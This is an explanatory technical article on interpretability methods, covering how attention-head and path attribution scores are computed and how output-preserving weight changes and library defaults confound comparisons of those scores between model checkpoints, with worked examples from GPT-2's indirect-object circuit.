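# Confounds in comparing attention-head and path attribution scores across model checkpoints

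## How attribution scores are computed, and when two checkpoints count as doing the same thing

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain neural networks by their internal parts. Much of this work on language models relies on attribution scores, which estimate how much one part of a model contributes to its output on some kind of prompt. The part is usually an attention head, a unit that copies information from earlier words to the position where the model is about to predict the next word. It can also be a connection between two heads.

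Researchers sometimes compute the same score on two checkpoints, which are saved sets of a model's weights from different points in training, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. If a head scores 1.2 before fine-tuning and 1.8 after, fine-tuning may have given the head a bigger role. But the score also depends on the size of the other activations, the weights that turn activations into predictions, the model's confidence and, for methods that approximate the score to save compute, the approximation error, so it can rise even if the head's role hasn't grown.

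### From the residual stream to a logit difference

The sensible next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes prompts of this form, a task they called indirect object identification. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads that together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Name Mover heads do the last step by attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output. S-Inhibition heads act earlier and steer the Name Movers away from "John".

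Inside the model, every word position has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of a layer work independently and simply add their outputs to this sum. The other main components, the MLPs (small feed-forward networks, one per layer), add theirs too. At the last position of the prompt the stream is therefore

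$$x = e + \sum_c o_c$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the last input token and $o_c$ is the output of component $c$.

Two operations, together called the readout, turn $x$ into one number per vocabulary token, the logit. The final normalization divides the stream by a measure of its size, $\sigma(x)$, which is the standard deviation of its entries in LayerNorm (used by GPT-2) or their root mean square in RMSNorm. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the normalized stream into logits. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

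For the example prompt the natural quantity is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{d \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + b$$

Here $d$ is the unembedding row for "Mary" minus the row for "John", multiplied by the normalization's learned gains (and, for LayerNorm, with the mean subtraction included). The constant $b$ comes from the normalization's bias. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The constant can be a sizeable part of the total. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda puts it at about 1 in favour of "John", on a total of about 3, and recommends averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles, so that it cancels.

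### Scores read off the final stream

Apart from $\sigma(x)$, the formula for $\Delta$ is a plain sum over components. Direct logit attribution (DLA) exploits this by holding $\sigma$ at the value observed in the run:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_c = \frac{d \cdot o_c}{\sigma(x)}$$

DLA needs only one forward pass. The researcher saves the head's output at the last position and the normalization scale $\sigma$, then takes the dot product of the output with $d$ and divides by $\sigma$. The scores for all components and the embedding sum to exactly $\Delta - b$, but a head's score only approximates the effect of removing that head, because removal would also change $\sigma$. DLA implicitly uses a baseline of zero and works only for metrics that are linear in the logits.

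The direct effect answers the removal question exactly. It takes the head's output out of the final stream and recomputes the normalization:

$$\mathrm{DE}_c = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x - o_c)$$

A mean value, or the head's output on another prompt, can stand in for zero, and any function of the logits can replace $\Delta$.

The examples throughout use invented numbers. Suppose $d \cdot x = 36$, $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 0$, so the logit difference is 3.6. Suppose also that a Name Mover supplies 12 of the 36, so its DLA is 12/10 = 1.2. If removing the head lowers the stream's scale $\sigma$ to 9.6, the remaining logit difference is 24/9.6 = 2.5, and the direct effect is 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1. The gap between the DLA and the direct effect depends on how much removing the head changes the scale.

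Published versions of DLA treat the normalization differently. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) omits it for simplicity and splits the logits into a direct part, the head's output times the unembedding, and an indirect part, everything that later layers do in response. Wang and colleagues also used raw dot products with the unembedding in one analysis, and noted that these are not properly scaled. The omission did little harm there, because they were only checking whether attention to a name correlates with writing that name. It matters much more when comparing checkpoints, because if every component's output doubled, the raw projections would double while the normalized logits stayed the same.

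### Replacing an activation and rerunning the model

Neither score includes what a head does by way of later components. An S-Inhibition head may write almost nothing in the direction of "Mary" and still decide the answer, since the Name Movers depend on it. Activation patching captures such effects. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes: run a source prompt and save its activations, run a target prompt normally, then run the target prompt again with one activation overwritten by its value from the source run. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, slightly simplified, the effect on a metric $L$ is

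$$I_c = L\big(x \mid o_c \leftarrow o_c(x')\big) - L(x)$$

where $x$ now stands for the original prompt and $x'$ for the counterfactual one. The result is exact, in that the model really runs with the replacement in place. With this sign, a head that helps to produce "Mary" gets a negative number.

The attribution score depends on what replaces the activation. Setting the output to zero is the simplest option, but Wang and colleagues found it noisy and pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant. They instead used the head's mean output over prompts with the same sentence template but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that some name belongs in the slot but removes which name it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer a specific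 counterfactual prompt because it lets the researcher vary one property and control for the rest. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the identity and the position of the right answer. If the first two names are also swapped, only the identity changes.

Wang and colleagues patched the four S-Inhibition heads together, using counterfactuals that disturbed different signals. The logit difference fell from a baseline of 3.55 to 2.45 when the repeated name was random but its position was right, to −0.99 when the position was inverted but the name was right, and to −3.16 when both were inverted. The measured effect of the same heads in the same checkpoint was therefore 1.1, 4.5 or 6.7 logits, depending on the counterfactual.

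The score also depends on the direction of patching. Noising puts counterfactual activations into a normal run to test whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts normal activations into a counterfactual run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components feeding a third. If the third needs both inputs, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either input is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, and noising only one doesn't break it.

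The two-name circuit contains a case where one input is enough. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three main Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, called Backup Name Movers, took over. An exact patching score therefore depends on both the head and whatever compensates for it. If fine-tuning weakened the backups but left a Name Mover's weights unchanged, knocking out that Name Mover would reduce the logit difference more than before, and its score would rise.

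Activation patching can use any output metric, but the metrics behave differently. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus in the literature on which metric to use or on other methodological choices. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only when a patch pushes the answer across a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that a patch that merely damages the model can move the difference towards zero and so look like a specific effect.

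### Gradient estimates of the same quantity

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for every component it tests. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, by Kramár and colleagues' count. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed from work begun at the AI company Anthropic, replaces all those runs with a first-order estimate:

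$$\hat I_c = \big(o_c(x') - o_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_c}$$

The baseline is normally another prompt. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component at once. Nanda estimates that, for all heads and positions of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each one separately.

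The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the estimate fails. The first occurs when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full replacement would change the weight a great deal. The second occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, because a small error in either one can then be large relative to the remainder. The estimate is usually better for a single head than for a whole residual stream.

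The final normalization causes trouble here as well. Take the removal of the Name Mover from the final stream, and assume that the product of the head's entries with the stream's entries averages 5 and that the head's own mean square is 2.16. These figures bring the squared scale from 100 to 92.16, and so the scale from 10 to 9.6. The gradient estimate of the drop in logit difference is

$$\frac{d \cdot o_c}{\sigma} - \Delta\,\frac{x \cdot o_c}{n\sigma^2} = 1.2 - 3.6 \times \frac{5}{100} = 1.02$$

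where $x$ is again the stream and $n$ its number of entries. The exact drop is 1.1. Nanda suggests treating the normalization factors as constants when they play no part in the computation of interest. A researcher who does so gets 1.2, the DLA value. So one head in one checkpoint has three different scores for the same removal, and two of them differ only by a setting in the code.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the idea to connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the connection from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$ by multiplying the change in what $u$ sends by the gradient at the point where $v$ receives it:

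$$\hat I_{u \to v} = \big(o_u(x') - o_u(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial z_v}$$

with $z_v$ the input of $v$. They average the absolute values over prompt pairs, rank the connections and keep the top ones as the circuit. The absolute value has a cost for comparisons over time, since a connection that helped the right answer by 1 logit in one checkpoint and hurt it by 1 logit in the next keeps the same score. A later variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points on the way from one input to the other; the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives greater faithfulness of the resulting circuits as its purpose.

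Gradient methods also need a metric that is differentiable and has a non-zero gradient at the unpatched run. Accuracy doesn't work because it is flat almost everywhere. The KL divergence between the patched and original output distributions, a common measure of overall change, doesn't work either. As Syed and colleagues explain, it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and every component would score zero.

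### Patching along a path

Path patching measures a sender's effect on a chosen receiver while other routes stay fixed. In Wang and colleagues' version, the researcher first saves activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. The researcher then reruns the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run and every other head frozen at its original output, while MLPs and normalizations recompute. The researcher saves the receiver's input from this run, inserts it into a final run on the original prompt, lets everything after the receiver recompute, and reads the logit difference. The result is exact for the routes it includes.

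Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs when they measure a head's "direct effect" on the logits, so their measure includes routes through later MLPs. The direct effect defined above, by subtraction from the final stream, excludes those routes. Two papers can therefore report different direct effects for the same Name Mover head and both be correct.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. A network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum, becomes

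$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

and to test whether the route through both layers matters, the researcher feeds the counterfactual prompt to $x_3$ alone. The counterfactual may be another sample, an altered prompt, a mean or zero.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report results as a proportion explained, which is one minus the ratio of the effect of replacing all supposedly unimportant paths to the effect of replacing the whole input. Ratios of this kind are common. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, give the logit difference after ablation as a percentage of the logit difference before it. Share normalization, which divides a component's score by the total effect on the same prompts, can still mislead when comparing checkpoints. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that when the metric is the model's loss and the network is usually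 right with high confidence, the total effect in the denominator is very large, so even a poor hypothesis comes out near 100%. The same poor hypothesis could then score better on a more confident checkpoint.

| Score | Exact or approximate | Baseline | Output metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Exact split of the observed logits; approximate for removal | Zero, implicitly | A logit or logit difference |
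| Direct effect | Exact, later layers excluded | Zero; a mean or another prompt also possible | Any function of the logits |
| Activation patching | Exact, later layers included | Another prompt; zero or a mean in ablation | Any |
| Attribution patching | First-order estimate | Usually another prompt | Differentiable, gradient not zero |
| Edge attribution patching | First-order estimate for one connection | Usually another prompt | Differentiable, gradient not zero |
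| Path patching | Exact for the chosen routes | Another prompt; zero or a mean also possible | Any |

### Three meanings of "no change in function"

A claim that a head's role grew depends on what counts as the role staying the same. Researchers use at least three criteria for this, often without naming them.

The strictest criterion for outputs is that both checkpoints assign the same probability to every possible next token on every prompt. A change of weights that meets this criterion is called function-preserving, but it may still change attribution scores. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Rotation preserves dot products, so a DLA score computed from the rotated vectors also stays the same. In contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda observe that adding 1 to every logit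 doesn't change the output probabilities but can change a score based on the logit of "Mary" alone. Scores based on the logit difference can change too. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any bias in the values it copies adds the same constant vector to its output on every prompt. Moving that vector into the bias of the whole layer leaves the residual stream unchanged but changes the head's DLA by the vector's projection on $d$. The head's zero-ablation score also changes, but its score under patching from another prompt doesn't, because the constant is present in both runs and cancels.

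A looser standard requires only that both checkpoints give the same top answer to every prompt. Their confidence can still differ. If all logits in the example are multiplied by 1.5, the model still picks "Mary", but the odds rise from 37:1 to about 221:1. The Name Mover's DLA rises from 1.2 to 1.8, although its share of the logit difference remains one third. This standard also has to specify which tokens count as candidate answers. Wang and colleagues found the right name ahead of the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task. The prompts differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from the criterion, because beating one rival name is easier than beating the entire vocabulary.

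People who say that fine-tuning "changed how the model does it" usually have a third standard in mind, the same internal algorithm, which is the hardest to define. The procedure of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other does not specify which heads carry it out or how strongly they write. If one Name Mover took over half of another's contribution, their attribution scores would change but the procedure would not. Algorithms can even be compared across different models. Lan and colleagues describe sub-circuits with analogous functions in GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B, which have no heads in common. Two checkpoints can also produce identical outputs using different algorithms.

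Patching results also don't always show which algorithm a model uses. In GPT-2 small, patching shows information about the second "John" moving to the end of the prompt around layers 7 and 8. This result fits a circuit that first marks "John" as a duplicate and then moves the mark. Nanda points out that it fits equally well with a circuit that moves the name itself and checks for duplicates at the end.

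### What would show that a head's role grew

Suppose a head has score $s$ in checkpoint A and a higher score $s'$ in checkpoint B. What would justify concluding that its role grew?

For DLA one can write out the possible sources of the difference. A dot product is a product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

$$s = \frac{|d|\,|o|\cos(d, o)}{\sigma}$$

A rise from 1.2 to 1.8 could come from a longer $d$, which is a change in the readout, or from a smaller $\sigma$, which reflects the whole residual stream. In both cases the head's output may be identical. The rise could also come from a longer $o$ or from better alignment between $o$ and $d$. A longer $o$ is a change in what the head writes, though it means little if all the other components grew in proportion. Alignment can improve because either vector turned towards the other. Patching scores can't be written as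 a product of these factors, because they also depend on the later layers.

Comparing scores across two checkpoints requires the same prompts, counterfactuals, metric and treatment of normalization, and an approximation error smaller than the difference $s' - s$. The harder requirement is to state which of the three standards the claim is measured against, and then to show that the difference could not have come from a change that preserves the function by that standard. One can either prove that no such change affects the score, or measure how far such changes moved the score between these two checkpoints and find that it was too little to explain the difference. The claim "the head adds more logits for Mary" requires little of this. "The head supplies a larger part of the preference for Mary" must at least still hold after all the logits are rescaled, and "the head does something new" requires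 evidence about the algorithm, which a single number per head seldom provides.

Fine-tuning adds a complication because it can change every head at once. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot establish whether a head with a patching effect of 0.5 logits would still contribute 0.5 if an upstream head changed. They propose changing the upstream head and then measuring the downstream head's effect again. They tried this on the two-name circuit by changing an S-Inhibition head and keeping the Name Mover's output as it was. In the median run, the Name Mover's contribution shifted by just 2.62% of its usual magnitude. They treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads remained unresolved. It also covers only one connection in one small model, and the intervention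 was much narrower than a round of training.

An unchanged score can be just as misleading. If the Name Mover head doubled its output while the residual stream's scale also doubled, its direct logit attribution (DLA) would still be 1.2.

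## Algebra: weight changes that alter scores and leave every output probability unchanged

Several kinds of change to a transformer's weights leave every next-token probability the same on every prompt but alter some of the scores researchers use to judge a head. One example is doubling a head's output together with the scale of the residual stream. If fine-tuning made such a change, those scores would differ between the two checkpoints even though the model's behaviour didn't.

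This example again uses a Name Mover head, with rounder invented numbers. The head's output has a projection of 6 on $d$, the direction that favours "Mary" over "John". The final stream has a scale $\sigma$ of 3, so the head's DLA is 6/3 = 2.

### Multiplying everything written to the residual stream

Suppose someone multiplies the token and position embeddings by a positive number $a$, and does the same to the output weights and output biases of every attention layer and MLP. The stream that enters the first layer is now $a$ times as large. But in most current models each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, and the scale has grown by the same factor:

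$$\frac{a x}{\sigma(a x)} = \frac{a x}{a\,\sigma(x)} = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}$$

The first layer therefore receives the same input as before, does the same computation, and adds $a$ times its old output to the stream. The stream entering the second layer is again exactly $a$ times the old one, and the same holds for every later layer. The final normalization then removes the factor before the model computes its logits. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves that RMSNorm removes such a factor. LayerNorm does too, because the mean it subtracts is also multiplied by $a$.

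The head's DLA doesn't move, since $a$ appears above and below the line. With $a = 2$ the projection is 12 and the scale is 6, and 12/6 is still 2. The direct effect stays the same because $x$ and $x - o_c$ both grow by $a$. In activation patching and path patching, the replacement from the other prompt is also $a$ times as large, so the patched run is the old patched run with a longer stream. In attribution patching, the difference between the two activations grows by $a$ while the gradient shrinks by $a$:

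$$\big(a\,o_c(x') - a\,o_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{a}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = \hat I_c$$

The same holds for EAP, provided the code takes the gradient at the stream, before the receiver's normalization.

Other common measurements do change. The raw projection rises from 6 to 12, the head's output doubles in length, and the gradient at that output halves in length. A researcher who compared only one of these measurements before and after fine-tuning could not tell whether the head had become stronger or the whole stream had been uniformly rescaled.

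In real models the cancellation is not quite exact. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write the scale out in full:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This constant doesn't grow with the stream. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001 and the stream's variance is 9, doubling the stream changes the normalized values by less than one part in a million. If the variance were only 0.0001, which could happen in early layers of a model with very small embeddings, they would rise by 3.6%. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by $a^2$ makes the equality exact again.

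Some models also use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to compute logits. Multiplying that matrix by $a$ also multiplies the logits by $a$, which makes the model more confident. Dividing the gains and biases of the final normalization by $a$ undoes this and leaves the direction $d$, which includes the gains, unchanged.

Models that normalize what a block writes instead of what it reads are a bigger exception. In the language models OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, the combined output of an attention layer goes through an RMSNorm before it joins the stream. Multiplying the layer's output matrix by $a$ therefore leaves the stream unchanged, because the norm cancels the factor. To enlarge the stream by $a$ without changing the model's outputs, one has to multiply the embeddings and the gains of these norms by $a$ and divide the weights that read from the stream by $a$, because blocks read the stream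 without normalizing it first.

DLA is easy to miscompute in such models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that computing each head's contribution from its output matrix alone, without the block's norm, overstated what reached the residual stream about threefold. Doubling the output matrix would make this a sixfold error without changing the model's outputs. Reblitz-Richardson recommends including the norm and checking that the heads' contributions add up to what the block actually writes to the stream. The check needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a test that only looks for missing contributions will miss an overestimate.

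### Adding one vector to every unembedding row

A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding row with the normalized final stream. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row shifts all the logits on a given prompt by the same amount, the dot product of $v$ with that stream, so the probabilities stay the same.

The logit difference also stays the same, because $v$ drops out when one row is subtracted from another. DLA for the logit difference and any patching score that uses this metric are therefore unchanged, but DLA for a single token can change. Suppose the head's output has a projection of 9 on the row for "Mary" and 3 on the row for "John", giving single-token scores of 3 and 1. Adding a vector on which the head's output has a projection of −12 changes the scores to −1 and −3. The head now appears to suppress "Mary", although it still contributes 2 more to the logit for "Mary"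 than to the logit for "John" and no probability has changed. Even the sign of a single-token score can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Patching has the same problem when the metric is a single logit, but not when it is a log probability.

The usual remedy is to centre the unembedding by subtracting the average row $\bar u$ from every row. Any shared vector then cancels:

$$(u_t + v) - (\bar u + v) = u_t - \bar u$$

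TransformerLens includes a function for this subtraction in its `weight_processing` module. The stated purpose is to avoid being misled by components that add something to every logit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) builds the same subtraction into its formula for a component's contribution.

A centred score is less stable across checkpoints than the logit difference because it compares "Mary" with the average of the whole vocabulary. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a head's contributions to "Mary" and "John" unchanged but lowers its contribution to every other token by 1. Its centred score for "Mary" rises by almost 1, while the logit difference between the names stays the same. The probabilities have changed, so centring hasn't failed, but the change doesn't affect the choice between the two names. Adding new tokens to the vocabulary during fine-tuning also changes the set of rows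 in the average.

If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the added vector would also change the input embeddings, so shifting the rows requires making separate copies first.

### Adding the all-ones vector under LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries before dividing by their standard deviation. If a component adds a number $k$ to every entry, the mean also rises by $k$, so subtracting the mean removes the change. A component can therefore write any multiple of the all-ones vector, even a different multiple on each prompt, without affecting any later computation. The TransformerLens notes *further comments* point out that the model never uses this direction, so the stream effectively has one dimension fewer than its nominal width.

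DLA stays the same if the code subtracts the mean, as the definition of $d$ requires, because $d$ is then perpendicular to the all-ones vector. The direct effect and all forms of patching also stay the same, because every later normalization removes the addition. Attribution patching gives the same result because moving the output along the all-ones direction does not affect the metric, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

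Code that skips the mean subtraction gives a different answer. Suppose a head's output has a mean of zero and the entries of the uncentred "Mary" minus "John" direction add up to 3. Adding 1 to every entry of the head's output raises the raw projection from 6 to 9, and the score after dividing by the scale from 2 to 3.

The effect on activation lengths can be much larger. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 entries, so adding 1 to each entry of an output with zero mean adds 768 to its squared length. An output of length 10 grows to about 29.5 without changing the model's predictions.

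RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* names this as its main difference from LayerNorm. In Llama-style models, which use RMSNorm, adding the all-ones vector generally changes the predictions. Applying LayerNorm's centring to such a model would be a mistake, and for RMSNorm models TransformerLens tells users to turn off the centring that accompanies folding.

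### Folding the normalization weights

After dividing by the scale, LayerNorm multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The next matrix then multiplies the result. Doubling a gain and halving the matrix weights that receive it changes nothing, so neither number means much on its own. Folding merges them. With $\gamma$ for the gains, $\beta$ for the normalization's biases, and $W$ and $b$ for the weights and bias of the next layer,

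$$W_{\text{eff}} = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W, \qquad b_{\text{eff}} = b + \beta W$$

The mean subtraction can also go into the neighbouring weights. Baroni and colleagues point out that the division by $\sigma$ can't, because it is not linear. Code still has to compute the scale for each prompt.

Folding doesn't change the DLA of a logit difference, provided the unfolded calculation also includes the gains. Suppose the head's projection on the raw unembedding rows is 3 and a uniform gain of 2 makes it 6. A script that omits the gain reports a DLA of 3/3 = 1. If fine-tuning halved the gain and doubled the unembedding, the same script would report 2, and the head's contribution would seem to have doubled. A script that includes the gain reports 2 for both checkpoints. Because the gain and the unembedding can trade off in this way, it is also unsafe to compare the lengths of raw unembedding rows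 between checkpoints.

Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside when they described rotations of the residual stream, and the gains also restrict which of those rotations preserve the model's function. *ARO* (2026) explains that any rotation still does so with an RMSNorm that has no gains, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. With separate gains, a general rotation would mix entries that the norm multiplies by different amounts. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that reordering the entries and flipping their signs still preserves the function, as long as the gains are reordered in the same way. Folding the gains into the next matrices allows any rotation again. None of these changes affects a correctly computed DLA, but they can affect any measure that singles out one entry of the stream.

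### Moving a constant from a head to its layer

An attention head computes a value vector for each earlier position, averages these vectors using its attention weights $A_j$, and multiplies the result by its output matrix. Many models add a bias $b_V$ to every value vector. Since the attention weights sum to 1, this adds a constant to the head's output:

$$o_h = \sum_j A_j\,(\hat x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O = \sum_j A_j\,\hat x_j W_V W_O \;+\; b_V W_O$$

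where $\hat x_j$ is the normalized stream at position $j$. To move the constant, one sets $b_V$ to zero and adds $b_V W_O$ to the output bias of the whole attention layer.

Suppose this constant supplies 1.5 of the head's projection of 6. After the move, the projection is 4.5 and the DLA falls from 2 to 1.5. The direct effect with a zero baseline and the effect of zero ablation with the later layers rerun also change, because removing the head no longer removes the constant.

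Scores based on a difference between prompts don't change. Suppose the head's projection before the move is 6 on the original prompt and −3 on a counterfactual prompt where "John" is the right answer. Replacing the first output with the second lowers the projection by 9. After the move the two values are 4.5 and −4.5, which also differ by 9. Activation patching, path patching and attribution patching therefore give the same results, provided the baseline is another prompt. Mean ablation scores don't change either, because the mean output contains the same constant.

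A model without value biases can still have a constant of this kind. The bias of the LayerNorm that precedes attention passes through the value matrix and adds the same vector to every value vector. GPT-Neo, for example, has no value bias, so TransformerLens creates one filled with zeros to hold the result when it folds the LayerNorm bias. It can then move the constant to the layer's output bias.

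*further comments* argues that the value bias has nothing to do with its head, since it wouldn't matter which head in the layer held it. This is a good reason to prefer the smaller score and move the constant out of the head before comparing checkpoints. If fine-tuning shifts a constant from one head to another in the same layer, their unprocessed DLA scores will change by equal and opposite amounts. If it changes the layer's total constant, the model's predictions may change, but that effect should be attributed to the layer and not to any head.

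### Rescaling a head's value and output matrices

One can also multiply a head's value matrix and value bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its output matrix by $c$. The value vectors become $c$ times as long, and the output matrix shrinks them back:

$$(c\,W_V)\left(\tfrac{1}{c}W_O\right) = W_V W_O$$

On every prompt, the head writes the same vector as it did before the change, so its DLA, direct effect and all its patching scores stay the same. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains that the change remains exact in Llama-style models, because rotary position embeddings affect only queries and keys. In grouped-query attention, where several heads share one value matrix, the heads in a group have to use the same factor.

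The rescaling does matter for methods that judge a head by the size of its weights' gradients, which some researchers use to choose which heads to remove from a model. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the heads of trained models, confirmed that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads again by gradient size. Kim tested both the value and output matrices and the query and key matrices, which can be rescaled in the same way. In 66 tests on individual layers of language classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them gave the same top three every time.

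In the most extreme case, Kim removed 22 heads from an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy was 50.92% when the gradient ranking used to choose the heads came from the original weights, and 94.84% when it came from the rescaled weights. Only four of the removed heads differed, and the two versions of the model had made identical predictions before the removal.

Kim also proves that, unless some gradients are zero, one can choose the factors to produce any ranking of the heads. In the eight public checkpoints Kim examined, the paired matrices were already close to balanced, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them. But even mild rescaling changed which heads ranked highest. In 324 tests on the language model DistilBERT, the top three before and after overlapped by 79% on average under mild rescaling and by 51% under aggressive rescaling.

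Attribution patching avoids the problem because it multiplies a gradient by a difference in activations. This works even if a researcher applies it to the value vectors inside the head, where the difference grows by $c$ and the gradient shrinks by $c$. More generally, let $\delta$ be the difference, $g$ the gradient and $M$ any invertible matrix that changes the coordinates of the activations. Then

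$$(M\delta)\cdot(M^{-\top}g) = \delta\cdot g$$

This identity also covers uniform scaling and rotations of the stream, but it does not guarantee that the length of $\delta$ or $g$ alone stays the same.

According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), one can insert any invertible matrix, not just a scaling factor, between a head's value and output matrices, along with its inverse, without changing the head's output. TransformerLens has an optional function that picks a standard version of these matrices. It uses a singular value decomposition to turn the output matrix into a pure rotation, so the averaged value vector has the same length as the head's output. This makes the lengths of value vectors more comparable between checkpoints.

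The same survey notes that one can also renumber the heads in a layer. This is unlikely to matter when a researcher compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, but it does matter when the two models come from separate training runs, because head 9 in one run has no particular relation to head 9 in the other.

Dividing one head's output between several heads causes a more serious problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) observes that one can split a head linearly. Suppose one head has a DLA of 2, and another head in the same layer has the same attention pattern but writes nothing. One can copy the first head's value and output matrices into the second and halve the output matrix in each. The layer's output is unchanged, but each head now has a DLA of 1. Even exact patching gives a smaller effect for either head alone, though patching both together has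 the same effect as before. Two heads in a trained model are unlikely to have exactly the same attention pattern, but the Name Movers in GPT-2 small all attend to the same name, so much of what they write could shift between those in the same layer with little effect on the model's output.

### Library settings that apply the same changes

Researchers often apply several of these changes without noticing, because their software makes them when it loads a model. By default, TransformerLens used to fold the normalization weights, centre the unembedding, and remove the all-ones component from everything written to the residual stream. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library's new way of loading models keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. Someone who scored a base model with the old defaults and a fine-tuned model with the new ones could find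 a difference that came entirely from the software.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for DLA and warns that the original weights give wrong attributions. The warning is correct for code written for processed weights. A researcher who multiplies by the gains and subtracts the mean by hand will get the same logit-difference score from the original weights, except for the constants that processing moves out of the heads. For single-token scores, the researcher must also centre the unembedding.

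### A write that a later head erases

DLA can also mislead when nobody has changed the weights. Suppose head A writes a vector $w$ that no other component uses, and head B later writes $-w$. The final stream is the same as it would be without these writes. But if the projection of $w$ on $d$ is 9 and the scale is 3, the DLA of A rises by 3 and the DLA of B falls by 3. If A is the Name Mover, its score would go from 2 to 5 with no effect on the prediction.

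This symmetry is generally only approximate, because $w$ changes the stream's scale while it is there, and the normalizations in between then slightly alter what other components receive. But two heads in the same layer can cancel exactly, because no component reads the stream between their writes. Opposite constants in their value biases would be enough.

Erasing information plausibly helps a model because space in the residual stream is limited. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that use it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading information and writing its negative, which they called memory management.

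Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. Using 300 samples of training text, they measured how much of each component's output remained at later points in the residual stream. The output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, remained almost entirely until the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of it.

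To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the heads' value vectors and changed nothing else. After the attention in the heads' layer, 91% of L0H2's output remained in the residual stream, compared with 12% in a normal run. The erasure was therefore mostly a response to L0H2's output.

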